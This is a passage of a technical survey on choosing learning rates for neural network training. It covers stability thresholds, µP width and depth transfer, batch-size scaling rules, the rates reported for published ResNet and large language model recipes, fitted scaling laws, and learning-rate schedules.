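When the data are not separable, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, where the curvature is positive, so the usual stability threshold applies again. Suppose every input is 1, two thirds of the examples have one label, and the rest have the opposite label. The loss is ⅔ log(1 + e^(−w)) + ⅓ log(1 + e^w). Its minimum is at w = 0.69, where the curvature is 2/9, so the stability threshold is 9. At η = 20, gradient descent from w = 0 settles into a cycle of 9.4, 2.7 and −2.7. The bounded gradient prevents divergence, but the loss in the cycle never falls below 0.97, compared with a minimum of 0.64.

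Gradient descent may fail to converge from some starting points even when the step size is below the threshold at the minimum, as *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) discusses. Noisy labels are enough to put a linear classifier in this situation. A large network may still fit such labels, but it then has to learn the features that separate the data, and the theorems for networks of ordinary width do not cover that case.

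Large step sizes can still help when the loss has a finite minimizer. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) adds a penalty of strength λ to the logistic loss on separable data. With a small constant step size, gradient descent needs on the order of (1/λ) log(1/ε) iterations to reach accuracy ε. With a suitable large step size, it needs on the order of (1/√λ) log(1/ε) if λ is small compared with 1/N, and λ^(−2/3) log(1/ε) in general.

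### Can anyone compute the step?

Several of these theorems give η as an explicit formula. The table evaluates them for N = 1,000 and a margin of 0.1, at the shortest run that each theorem covers. The network row uses leaky softplus units and starting weights of zero, and the SGD row uses two classes, b = 10 and δ = 0.05. (The theorems for several classes define the margin slightly differently, which changes it by a factor of √2 for two classes.)

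| Theorem | Setting | Shortest run, in steps | η | Guaranteed final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Bartlett and colleagues | Full-batch, linear | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Musat and Boumal | Full-batch, linear, any number of classes | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cai, Wu and colleagues | Full-batch, two-layer | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 6,700 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues | SGD, linear | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 47 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

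The second row comes from a separate theorem by Musat and Boumal, with η = γ²T/32 and no logarithms in the bound. This step size is realistic to use for a linear classifier trained with full batches, but it requires a lower bound on γ, and finding the exact margin means first solving the classification problem by another method. The formulas for SGD and for networks are just as explicit, but they require runs that are far too long.

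## How the learning rate should change with width, depth and batch size

When no formula gives a usable learning rate for a large network, one can find a good rate for a small network by trying a dozen values. Scaling theories then predict the ratio between that rate and a good rate for a wider or deeper network, or for a larger batch. They do not prove that training converges at either size.

### How far one step moves the output

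Take a two-layer ReLU network with a multiplier c in front of the sum,

f(x) = c Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x),

with inputs of length 1 and incoming weights of variance 1. Let SGD take one step on a single example, with step size η_a for the outgoing weights and η_w for the incoming ones. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output (f(x) − y for the squared loss), then to first order the output changes by

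−g c² (η_a Σᵣ σ(wᵣ·x)² + η_w Σᵣ aᵣ²),

where the second sum covers only the active units. The mean of σ(wᵣ·x)² is ½, so the first sum is about m/2. About half of the units are active, so the second sum is about m/2 times the variance of the outgoing weights.

The table applies this to the standard and NTK parameterisations from the first section and to the maximal update parameterisation (µP) from Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020).

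| Parameterisation | c | Variance of aᵣ | η_a | η_w | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1/m | η | η | −ηg(m + 1)/2 |
| NTK | 1/√m | 1 | η | η | −ηg |
| µP | 1 | 1/m² | η/m | ηm | −ηg |

For a step to move the output by the same amount at every width, η must fall like 1/m in the standard parameterisation and stay constant in the other two. The factor multiplying −ηg is also the sharpness at a perfect fit to this example (for µP, after rescaling the weights to absorb the layers' different learning rates), so the stability threshold changes with width in the same way.

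We widen the network from 256 to 4,096 units and choose η so that one step removes half of an initial error of 1. The last two columns give the typical change in a hidden unit's input wᵣ·x.

| Parameterisation | η at width 256 | η at width 4,096 | Hidden change at 256 | Hidden change at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0039 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.000004 |
| NTK | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
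| µP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Keeping η = 0.0039 in the wider standard network would change the output by eight times the error, so training on the squared loss would diverge. Reducing η to 0.00024 prevents this, but the hidden units then barely change, which is called lazy training. The NTK network also becomes lazy, though more slowly. In µP, the hidden units change equally at both widths because the incoming weights have a step size of ηm, which rises from 128 to 2,048.

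Yang and Hu prove that this trade-off holds for all parameterisations in which the initial variances, multipliers and step sizes are powers of the width. If training neither diverges nor stalls in the infinite-width limit, the network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, as in lazy training, but not both. They also checked the limits on η by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. The largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/width in the standard parameterisation and stayed constant in µP.

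Adam needs different exponents because it moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. If a unit has m inputs and all its weight changes push in the same direction, its total input changes by an amount of order ηm, so the learning rate for those weights has to fall like 1/m. The number of inputs to the first layer does not grow with the width, so that layer can keep its rate. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's classification to Adam and other adaptive methods. The table below gives the µP rules for a deeper network that grows from width 256 to 4,096.

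| Weights | Initial variance | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | Unchanged | × 16 | Unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | ÷ 16 | Unchanged | ÷ 16 |
| Output | ÷ 256 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 |

### Copying a learning rate from a small model

These rules come from *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes tuning a narrow network in µP and copying the result to a wide one. In one test, ReLU networks with two hidden layers learned to classify CIFAR-10 images using SGD and cross-entropy loss. As width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate fell by roughly a factor of ten in the standard parameterisation. In µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

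In the largest test, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and width 256, then copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. This µP model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. But the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and it used 16-bit arithmetic, while the µP model needed 32-bit arithmetic to avoid frequent divergence. The search also covered settings other than the learning rate. The experiment therefore shows that the copied settings work at width 4,096, but not how much of the improvement came from the learning rate.

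In a smaller, cleaner test on German-to-English translation, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a transformer at a quarter of its final width, then used those settings to train the full model. They repeated the whole search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33. Tuning the full model directly with the same computing budget gave 35.00, and copying settings from the small model in the standard parameterisation made training diverge.

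Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, found that µP is not necessary for this, provided that each layer has its own exponent. They trained tens of thousands of transformer language models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using three optimisers and four parameterisations at 14 widths from 128 to 16,384. For each layer type, they tuned a constant factor at width 1,024 and reused it at all widths. They then searched for the best overall learning rate at each width and fitted a power law in width to the results. If the theory accounts for the whole effect of width, the fitted exponent should be zero.

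With Adam, the exponent was −0.05 for the standard parameterisation, −0.02 for NTK and −0.06 for µP. An exponent of −0.06 lowers the best rate by only 15% as width grows from 256 to 4,096. The fourth parameterisation, mean-field, is theoretically equivalent to µP but had an exponent of 0.26, which doubles the rate over the same range. Everett and colleagues attribute this largely to ε, a small constant in Adam's divisor that has too much effect when gradients are tiny.

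The standard parameterisation with separate layer rates achieved the lowest loss with Adam at the largest size, 2.572 compared with 2.590 for the best µP setting. With a single rate for all layers, the standard parameterisation reached 2.625. Everett and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 comparison in *Tensor Programs V* favoured µP because only µP had separate layer rates and tuned constants.

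They also questioned the assumption that all the weight changes push in the same direction. If the directions were random, a sum of m changes would grow only like √m, and Adam's hidden-layer rate could fall like 1/√m. Measured alignment lay between these extremes and varied during training. But when they used the 1/√m rule for the hidden layers, the best overall rate still fell with width m, with an exponent between −0.58 and −0.69 in the standard, NTK and µP networks. Multiplying the two factors gives a hidden-layer rate that falls roughly like 1/m, so full alignment predicts the learning rate better. All these runs lasted 50,000 steps. In other experiments, where larger models trained for longer, the best rate seemed to fall more steeply with width.

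### Why standard networks tolerate larger steps

Most practitioners still use the standard parameterisation with one learning rate for all layers. According to the infinite-width theory, SGD should then diverge unless the rate falls like 1/m as the width m grows, and at that rate the hidden layers should stop learning features. In practice, the best rate often falls only like 1/√m, and wide networks with the standard parameterisation learn features well.

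Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, first ruled out two explanations. They found that alignment hardly depends on width, which ruled out weaker alignment in wider networks. They also ruled out the catapult effect, in which an initial rise in the loss moves training to a flatter region, because even with this effect the largest stable rate in a two-layer linear network with the squared loss fell like 1/m.

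They attribute this to the loss function. With the squared loss, g = f(x) − y grows with the output, so an output that is too large produces an even larger step. With cross-entropy, g is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so each entry is at most 1 in size. The outputs may then grow with width while the gradients and hidden units stay bounded, much as the bounded gradient kept logistic regression from diverging at large steps.

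The limit then comes from the matrices between hidden layers. In such a matrix, one SGD step changes each unit's input by about the product of η, g, a backward signal of order 1/√m, and the sum of m squared activations. This product is of order η√m, so η has to fall like 1/√m. A network with a single hidden layer has no such matrix, so its largest stable rate need not fall at all. When the width of a deep standard network increases from 256 to 4,096, its largest stable rate therefore falls by a factor of 16 with the squared loss but only 4 with cross-entropy.

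Haas and colleagues confirmed these exponents on fully connected networks with widths up to 16,384 and on GPT-style language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The best rate was often close to the largest stable one. This may also explain why the best rate for the image classifier in *Tensor Programs V* fell roughly tenfold as its width grew 32-fold. That drop is closer to the predicted factor of √32, or 5.7, than to 32.

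The exponents for Adam depend on details of the architecture. In the GPT-style models, the best rate fell roughly like 1/√m when the normalisation layers had trainable scale factors. Without trainable scale factors, the exponent moved towards −1.

Cross-entropy loss does not entirely remove the learning rate's dependence on width. Haas and colleagues tested the standard parameterisation with the learning rates that Everett and colleagues recommend for each layer. On image data, the best rate still fell as the networks widened, although the largest stable rate did not. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend µP's learning rates for scaling up.

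### A proof for linear networks

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proves that the best learning rate converges to a positive limit as the width grows. The networks are linear, with any number D of trainable hidden matrices and frozen input and output layers. Training uses full-batch gradient descent on half the mean squared error. After one step, the best rate approaches

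η* = (N/D) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²,

where y is the vector of correct answers and Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ/d. For a single input of length √d this is 1/D, because each of the D matrices then removes a fraction 1/D of the error.

In the proof, the network's output after one step is a polynomial in η. As a µP network gets wider, every term except the linear one vanishes, so the loss approaches a quadratic in η with an explicit minimum. The distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the width, so making the network 16 times wider cuts the bound on this distance by a factor of four. After later steps, the higher powers of η don't vanish and the best rate has no simple formula, but Hayou proves that it still converges if only one rate minimizes the limiting loss.

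The theorem compares learning rates after a fixed number of steps, and even the best of them may leave the loss high, so it does not guarantee that training converges. Its constants are also unknown, so we cannot use it to confirm in advance that a network of width 256 is wide enough to tune on.

Hayou proves that the best learning rate after one step tends to zero as width increases in the standard parameterisation. He also remarks that it grows with width in the NTK parameterisation, which conflicts with Yang and Hu's constant limit. The conversion in the first section supports Yang and Hu. For these hidden weights, the NTK rate is m times the equivalent standard rate, which falls like 1/m, so the NTK rate should stay constant.

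Experiments with ReLU networks and Adam suggest that transfer extends beyond the theorem. The range of nearly optimal rates widened as training went on, and finding the right order of magnitude was almost enough. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that there is still no general proof. It cites an analysis by Yaida in which the leading terms of the µP dynamics do not depend on width, but smaller terms can accumulate over long training and shift the best rate.

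The best ratio between the layers' rates can also change with training time. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) calculates the first two steps of gradient descent in linear networks. In a two-layer network, unequal rates gave the lowest test loss after one step, but equal rates became locally optimal after two. Width exponents do not determine such constant ratios, so Everett and colleagues had to tune them.

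### Tests and failures in 2026

Recent results mostly support transferring the learning rate across widths, with some clear exceptions. In *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), an optimiser that normalises the rows of each update had nearly the same best peak learning rate for models of very different sizes. This was true even of one variant that violates the usual assumptions of µP theory. The search covered six rates, each 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so it could have missed a moderate shift in the best rate.

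*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that the best learning rate did not transfer in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weight vectors at a fixed length, but transferred almost perfectly after a change of parameterisation. *LpWM* (2026) applied µP to world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, and found that the learning rate usually transferred across width. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) used µP for networks that approximate calculations in particle physics. This worked over a range of network sizes, but copying the learning rate to very large networks caused a clear instability.

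Weight decay is one reason transfer can weaken during long runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that µP transfer works mainly early in training and that extending it requires adjusting the weight decay. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01 at width 256, the influence of earlier weight values decays over about 1,000 steps. Under µP, the learning rate for hidden layers falls to 0.000625 at width 4,096, and the decay takes about 16,000 steps. Multiplying λ by 16 brings it back to about 1,000.

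### Depth

In a plain linear network, Hayou's best rate falls like 1/D. Transformers instead consist of residual blocks. The depth rules multiply what each block adds to its input by D^(−α), where D is now the number of blocks:

h ← h + D^(−α) · block(h).

With Adam, a step changes each block's contribution by an amount on the order of ηD^(−α), so all D blocks together change the output by an amount on the order of ηD^(1−α). To keep the change in output constant as depth grows, η must scale like D^(α−1). If depth increases from 2 to 128 blocks, the rate therefore falls eightfold when α = ½ and stays the same when α = 1.

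Both choices keep the output stable, but Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1, which they call CompleteP. Suppose that a block multiplies its input by two weight matrices. When both matrices change, the product of the two changes has a size of order D^(α−1) relative to the linear terms. Only α = 1 keeps this relative size constant as depth grows. At α = ½ it shrinks, so each block behaves increasingly like its linear approximation.

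Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens (pieces of text). The best learning rate remained stable across depths only under CompleteP, and shifted under the standard parameterisation, µP and α = ½. In longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

In models with about 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP to reach the same loss at 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. Both methods used settings tuned on two-layer models. Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap to µP's settings becoming less suitable as depth increases, so separate tuning at 179 layers might have narrowed it.

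Researchers still disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth. *Tensor Programs V* found that the learning rate generally transferred across depth in transformers that normalise the input of each block, but not in those that normalise after the block. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that no value of α allows true transfer and that α = ½ works best in practice. For networks with parallel branches, *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement that every layer change equally and fixes only the average change over the layers.

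### Batch size

Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, popularised the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size grows by a factor of k. The argument for the rule is that if the gradients hardly change over k steps at rate η, each on b examples, then one step at rate kη on all kb examples moves the weights by about the same total amount. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on the ImageNet data set with a rate of 0.1 per 256 images. Accuracy was nearly the same at a batch size of 8,192 (a rate of 3.2) as at 256, but it dropped at larger batches. They raised the rate gradually over the first five passes through the data, because gradients change too quickly at the start for the argument to hold.

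A quadratic loss shows why the linear scaling rule must eventually fail. Suppose one small step multiplies the error by 0.99. Then 32 small steps multiply it by 0.72, and one step at 32 times the learning rate multiplies it by 0.68, which is close. But 256 small steps multiply it by 0.08, while one step at 256 times the rate multiplies it by −1.56, so repeated steps at that rate diverge.

Gradient noise sets another limit. Let s² be the variance of a single example's gradient, and let B = s²/‖∇F‖². The noise-dependent limit from the first section then becomes

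η = (1/L) / (1 + B/b).

This step also guarantees the most progress. It follows the linear rule only while b is much smaller than B. The critical step size for Valeyre's linear neuron has the same form.

For Adam the usual advice is to multiply the rate by √k. The same calculation explains it if one simplifies Adam by dividing the whole gradient by a single number, its typical length √(‖∇F‖² + s²/b). When noise dominates, a larger batch reduces this divisor, so each step already makes more progress at the same η. The best rate is then

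η = (‖∇F‖/L) / √(1 + B/b),

which grows like √b for small batches and levels off for large ones. The table shows both rates relative to their large-batch limits, for B = 1,000.

| Batch size, b | SGD | Simplified Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Neither rule holds once b is comparable to B, and B usually changes during training. If the gradient shrinks while the variation between examples persists, B rises, and the rules then apply to larger batches than they did at the start.

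Adam's running averages add a further restriction. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi et al., 2022) combines the square-root rule with multiplying 1 − β by k, so that each average covers the same number of examples as before. With the common setting β = 0.9 for the average of the gradients, this is impossible for k above 10, because 1 − β would exceed 1.

In *Tensor Programs V*, the best Adam learning rate shifted only slightly across batch sizes above about 32, although the square-root rule predicts that it should double each time the batch size quadruples. The result is compatible with the rule if those batches were already large compared with B, or if the loss changed too little with the learning rate to reveal the shift.

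## Learning rates in published training recipes

Image networks allow the most direct comparison with the bounds, because their developers usually train them with SGD. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, and trained versions with 20 to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 128 images and a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. They stopped at 64,000 steps, about 164 passes through the 50,000 training images.

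For the 110-layer network, an initial learning rate of 0.1 was slightly too large. He et al. therefore trained at 0.01 until the training error fell below 80%, which took about 400 steps, and then raised the rate to 0.1. Without this warm-up, the network took several passes through the data to start learning but reached similar accuracy.

The table lists four SGD recipes, all with a momentum of 0.9. The most recent, from *On residual network depth* (2025), uses a constant learning rate.

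| Source | Network | Data | Peak rate | Batch size | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | ResNet, 20 to 1,202 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 128 | Tenfold cuts at 50% and 75% of the run |
| He and colleagues | ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.1 | 256 | Tenfold cut whenever the error levels off |
| Goyal and colleagues | ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | 3.2 | 8,192 | Warm-up over five passes, then cuts |
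| *On residual network depth* | Residual network, 16 blocks | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 64 | Constant |

### Comparing a recipe with the bounds

Converted to the mean loss, the 1/N² bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the CIFAR-10 recipe's rate of 0.1 is 5,000 times that. Without the conversion, the rate would appear to be 250 million times the bound. Momentum raises the recipe's effective rate to 1, which is 50,000 times the converted bound. Even after the last cut, the nominal rate of 0.001 is 50 times the converted bound.

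The sharper bound, 1/‖H∞‖, is at least 2 for the mean loss, which is 20 times the recipe's nominal rate. The bound covers full-batch training of one layer in a very wide two-layer network with the squared loss, whereas the ResNet trains all its layers on small batches with cross-entropy, so the bound does not imply that a ResNet would train at a rate of 2.

The bound also assumes inputs of length 1. If one instead scales each of the 3,072 pixel values to have variance 1, and shrinks the initial weights to match, both bounds fall by a factor of 3,072:

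| Step size on the mean loss | Inputs of length 1 | Inputs of length √3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N² bound, converted | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/‖H∞‖ bound, worst case | 2 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet recipe, nominal rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither column fits a ResNet exactly, because a ResNet's first layer takes patches of 27 values instead of whole images, and batch normalisation cancels the scale of most weights. The size of those weights therefore changes the effective step but not the network's output. The two bounds differ by a factor of 100,000 in both columns, but the recipe's learning rate lies between them in one column and above both in the other. The VGG network that Cohen and colleagues trained with full-batch gradient descent is a closer comparison. It trained well at a learning rate of 0.16, half its initial stability threshold.

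### Recent language models

Developers of large language models now mostly use Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining weights. The next table draws on the developers' own reports *GLM-4.5* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2's size and optimiser come from *Kimi K2* (2025), while its learning rate, batch size and decay length are the values Poolside quotes. All six models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

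| Model | Active / total parameters | Peak rate | Largest batch, in tokens | Schedule after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32B / 1T | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 67M | Constant, then decay over the last 35% |
| GLM-4.5 | 32B / 355B | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 64M | Cosine to a tenth of the peak |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B / 284B | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 75.5M | Constant, then cosine to a tenth |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B / 1.6T | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 94.4M | Constant, then cosine to a tenth |
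| Laguna XS.2 | 3B / 33.4B | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 24M | Constant, then decay over the last 30% to a twentieth |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16B / 552B | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 100.6M | Constant, cosine to a tenth, then constant |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt. Kimi K2 uses MuonClip, which adds a safeguard against instability to Muon. The peak learning rates differ by a factor of only 2.5, although the active parameter counts differ by a factor of 16. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published learning rates for their flagship models.

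These rates cannot be included in the CIFAR-10 comparison, even though 2 × 10⁻⁴ looks close to 2 × 10⁻⁵, because rescaling the loss changes the equivalent SGD rate but not an Adam or Muon rate. The ratio between the SGD rate and the Adam or Muon rate can therefore take any value.

The SGD learning rate that would move the weights as far as a Muon update depends on the length of the gradient, which changes during training. DeepSeek rescales each Muon update so that its entries have a typical size of 0.18. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a learning rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ then moves the weights a total distance of 0.2 per update. To move them as far, SGD would need a learning rate of 2 if the gradient has length 0.1, or 20 if it has length 0.01. Even at these rates, SGD would move the weights in a different direction from Muon.

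Even two Muon rates may not be comparable, because some versions of Muon rescale the update and others don't. Without rescaling, the entries of an orthogonal matrix of this size are typically 1/64, so DeepSeek's 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to an unrescaled rate of 0.003. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a Muon rate of 0.013 for a small language model, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports a best rate of 0.03. These rates differ partly because of such conventions and partly because of model size and length of training.

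### How developers choose the rate

The simplest way to choose a learning rate for a small network is to try many. *On residual network depth* tested ten, from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹, with five random seeds each. Such a search is impractical for a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was, so developers have to infer the rate from smaller runs.

Some recipes reuse a rate tuned on a smaller model. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* tuned models with 77 million parameters and used the best rate again at 160 million and 354 million. At 160 million parameters, rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 made no meaningful difference. *TokEval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate tokenizers, uses µP to transfer rates to a wider model, and halves the AdamW rates because the model is twice as wide as the reference. A single published learning rate can leave out large differences between layers. *TokEval*'s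 base rates are 0.02 for the Muon matrices, 0.008 for the output layer, 0.30 for the input embeddings and 0.50 for single-number parameters.

Other papers measure how the best learning rate changes with scale. *Dobb* (2026) sweeps learning rates at four model sizes, the largest with 354 million parameters, and fits a power law to the optima. It uses this fit to guide its choice of 0.0025 for models with 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters.

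*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) gives a clear example of such a fit, together with its error. The experiment used a 208-million-parameter model and an optimiser that keeps the weights on a sphere of fixed radius. It varied the number of training tokens T from 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion and tested eight rates between 0.004 and 0.018. For each T, a quadratic in log η gave the best rate, and a power law through these optima gave

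η* = 24.27 · T^(−0.320).

The best rate falls from 0.015 at the smallest token budget to 0.006 at the largest. To estimate the law's error, the study left out one token budget at a time, refitted the law and predicted the missing optimum. The average error was 1.50%, but this measures accuracy only within or just outside the tested range, for one model size. The study cites earlier work that also found an exponent of 0.32 for AdamW, on other architectures and data, and suggests that the exponent might be universal.

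Poolside's law for Laguna XS.2 has a somewhat different exponent for the number of tokens and also depends on model size. Poolside trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, with 0.3 to 2.2 billion active parameters, at six rates from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻³ and five token budgets from 30 to 480 billion. After discarding cases where the loss was too flat to locate an optimum, it fitted

η* = 10^4.488 · P^(−0.4639) · T^(−0.2661),

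where P is the number of active parameters. The sweeps used batches of about 8 million tokens, and for a larger batch Poolside multiplies the result by the square root of the ratio. For Laguna XS.2 this gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, and Poolside used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to leave a small safety margin.

That run's token budget was more than 60 times the largest one measured. Using an exponent of −0.32 instead of −0.2661 over this range would lower the prediction by only about 20%. However, one production run cannot show whether another rate would have been better.

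Other developers' learning rates provide a rough check on Poolside's law. Poolside compared the law with Kimi K2, and the table also includes the two DeepSeek-V4 models. All rates are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Model | Law without batch correction | Law with batch correction | Rate used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
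| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The corrected law gives learning rates 1.4 to 1.8 times too high for the three models from other developers, and the uncorrected law gives rates that are too low. A correction weaker than the square root would fit them better, as expected if their batches are large enough for the benefit to level off. But the models also differ in architecture, data and decay length, and their developers may have been cautious. Poolside calls the Kimi K2 comparison suggestive rather than a validation.

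The power-law form is uncertain. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) re-examines the usual assumption that log η* is linear in the logarithms of data and model size. It also studies an effective learning rate that measures the step after normalising the weights, because the same η changes large weights proportionally less than small ones.

### Schedules and fixed stopping times

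A schedule multiplies the peak rate by a factor that changes during training. In a linear warm-up, this factor rises from zero to one over the first W steps. DeepSeek uses W = 2,000 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, less than half a percent of the roughly 447,000 training steps.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tested six warm-up lengths at each of five peak learning rates for the Muon optimizer, using a 100-million-parameter model and up to 128,000 training steps. The best warm-up length depended on both the peak rate and the length of training. At the lowest peak rate, short warm-ups were best and their exact length hardly mattered.

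After warm-up, the common choices for step t of T are:

- Cosine decay, with the factor ½(1 + cos(πt/T)).
- Linear decay, with the factor 1 − t/T.
- Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which holds the peak rate for most of the run and then lowers it. The decay can be linear or follow 1 − √s, where s is the completed fraction of the decay phase.

The table shows the learning rate as a percentage of its peak at different points in a run, excluding warm-up. The first four schedules are set to decay to zero.

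| Schedule | 25% of the run | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 85 | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| Linear | 75 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| WSD, linear decay over the last 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| WSD, 1 − √s decay over the last 30% | 100 | 100 | 42 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 33 | 10 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Cosine and linear schedules require choosing T in advance, so anyone who later decides to train for longer will have lowered the rate too early. With WSD, one can continue at the peak rate from a checkpoint in the constant phase, or run several short decays from that checkpoint to compare data mixtures, which is why Poolside chose WSD.

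Developers disagree about how well the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule performs. The GLM-4.5 team chose cosine because early WSD models scored worse on general benchmarks. Poolside also found that WSD with naive tuning sometimes did worse than well-tuned cosine with the same compute, so it fitted its scaling law to WSD runs specifically. The two schedules need different peak learning rates, so comparing them at the same peak puts one at a disadvantage.

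The Robbins–Monro conditions depend only on the tail of an infinite schedule, so they do not constrain these recipes, which end at a finite step T. One could extend any of the schedules past T to satisfy or violate the conditions, and the weights at step T would be the same.

Training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash holds the learning rate constant at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for about the last 50,000 steps. In a finite run, the final rate only has to be small enough that the remaining noise is acceptable. A finite-horizon bound is more useful here than a limit theorem because it relates the step size to the number of steps available.

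### A convex bound that matches training curves

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a convergence bound that requires a convex loss describes real training surprisingly well. The bound allows the loss to have kinks and needs no smoothness constant.

A simpler version shows how the number of steps enters. Let Δ be the distance from the starting weights to a comparison point θ*, such as the nearest minimum, and suppose that the squared length of the batch gradients averages at most G². If the loss is convex, a step of size η changes the expected squared distance to θ* by at most

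−2η(F(θ) − F(θ*)) + η²G².

The squared distance cannot become negative, so adding up T steps gives

average loss − F(θ*) ≤ Δ²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = Δ/(G√T), where it equals ΔG/√T. A run four times as long should therefore use half the step size.

Practitioners keep the final weights, so Schaipp and colleagues use a 2023 bound by Defazio and colleagues on the final loss instead of the average. The bound has the form A/η + Bη, where η is the peak rate and both A and B depend on the schedule. Part of B grows when steps are large compared with the total length of the steps still to come, so lowering the rate near the end reduces it. With a constant rate, this part adds a factor that grows like √log T, which a final decay removes.

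The next table evaluates the bound for a long run, with 50,000 steps for the constant schedule.

| Schedule | Best peak rate, in units of Δ/(G√T) | Bound on the final excess loss, in units of ΔG/√T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| WSD, linear decay over the last 20% | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Linear | 1.0 | 2.0 |

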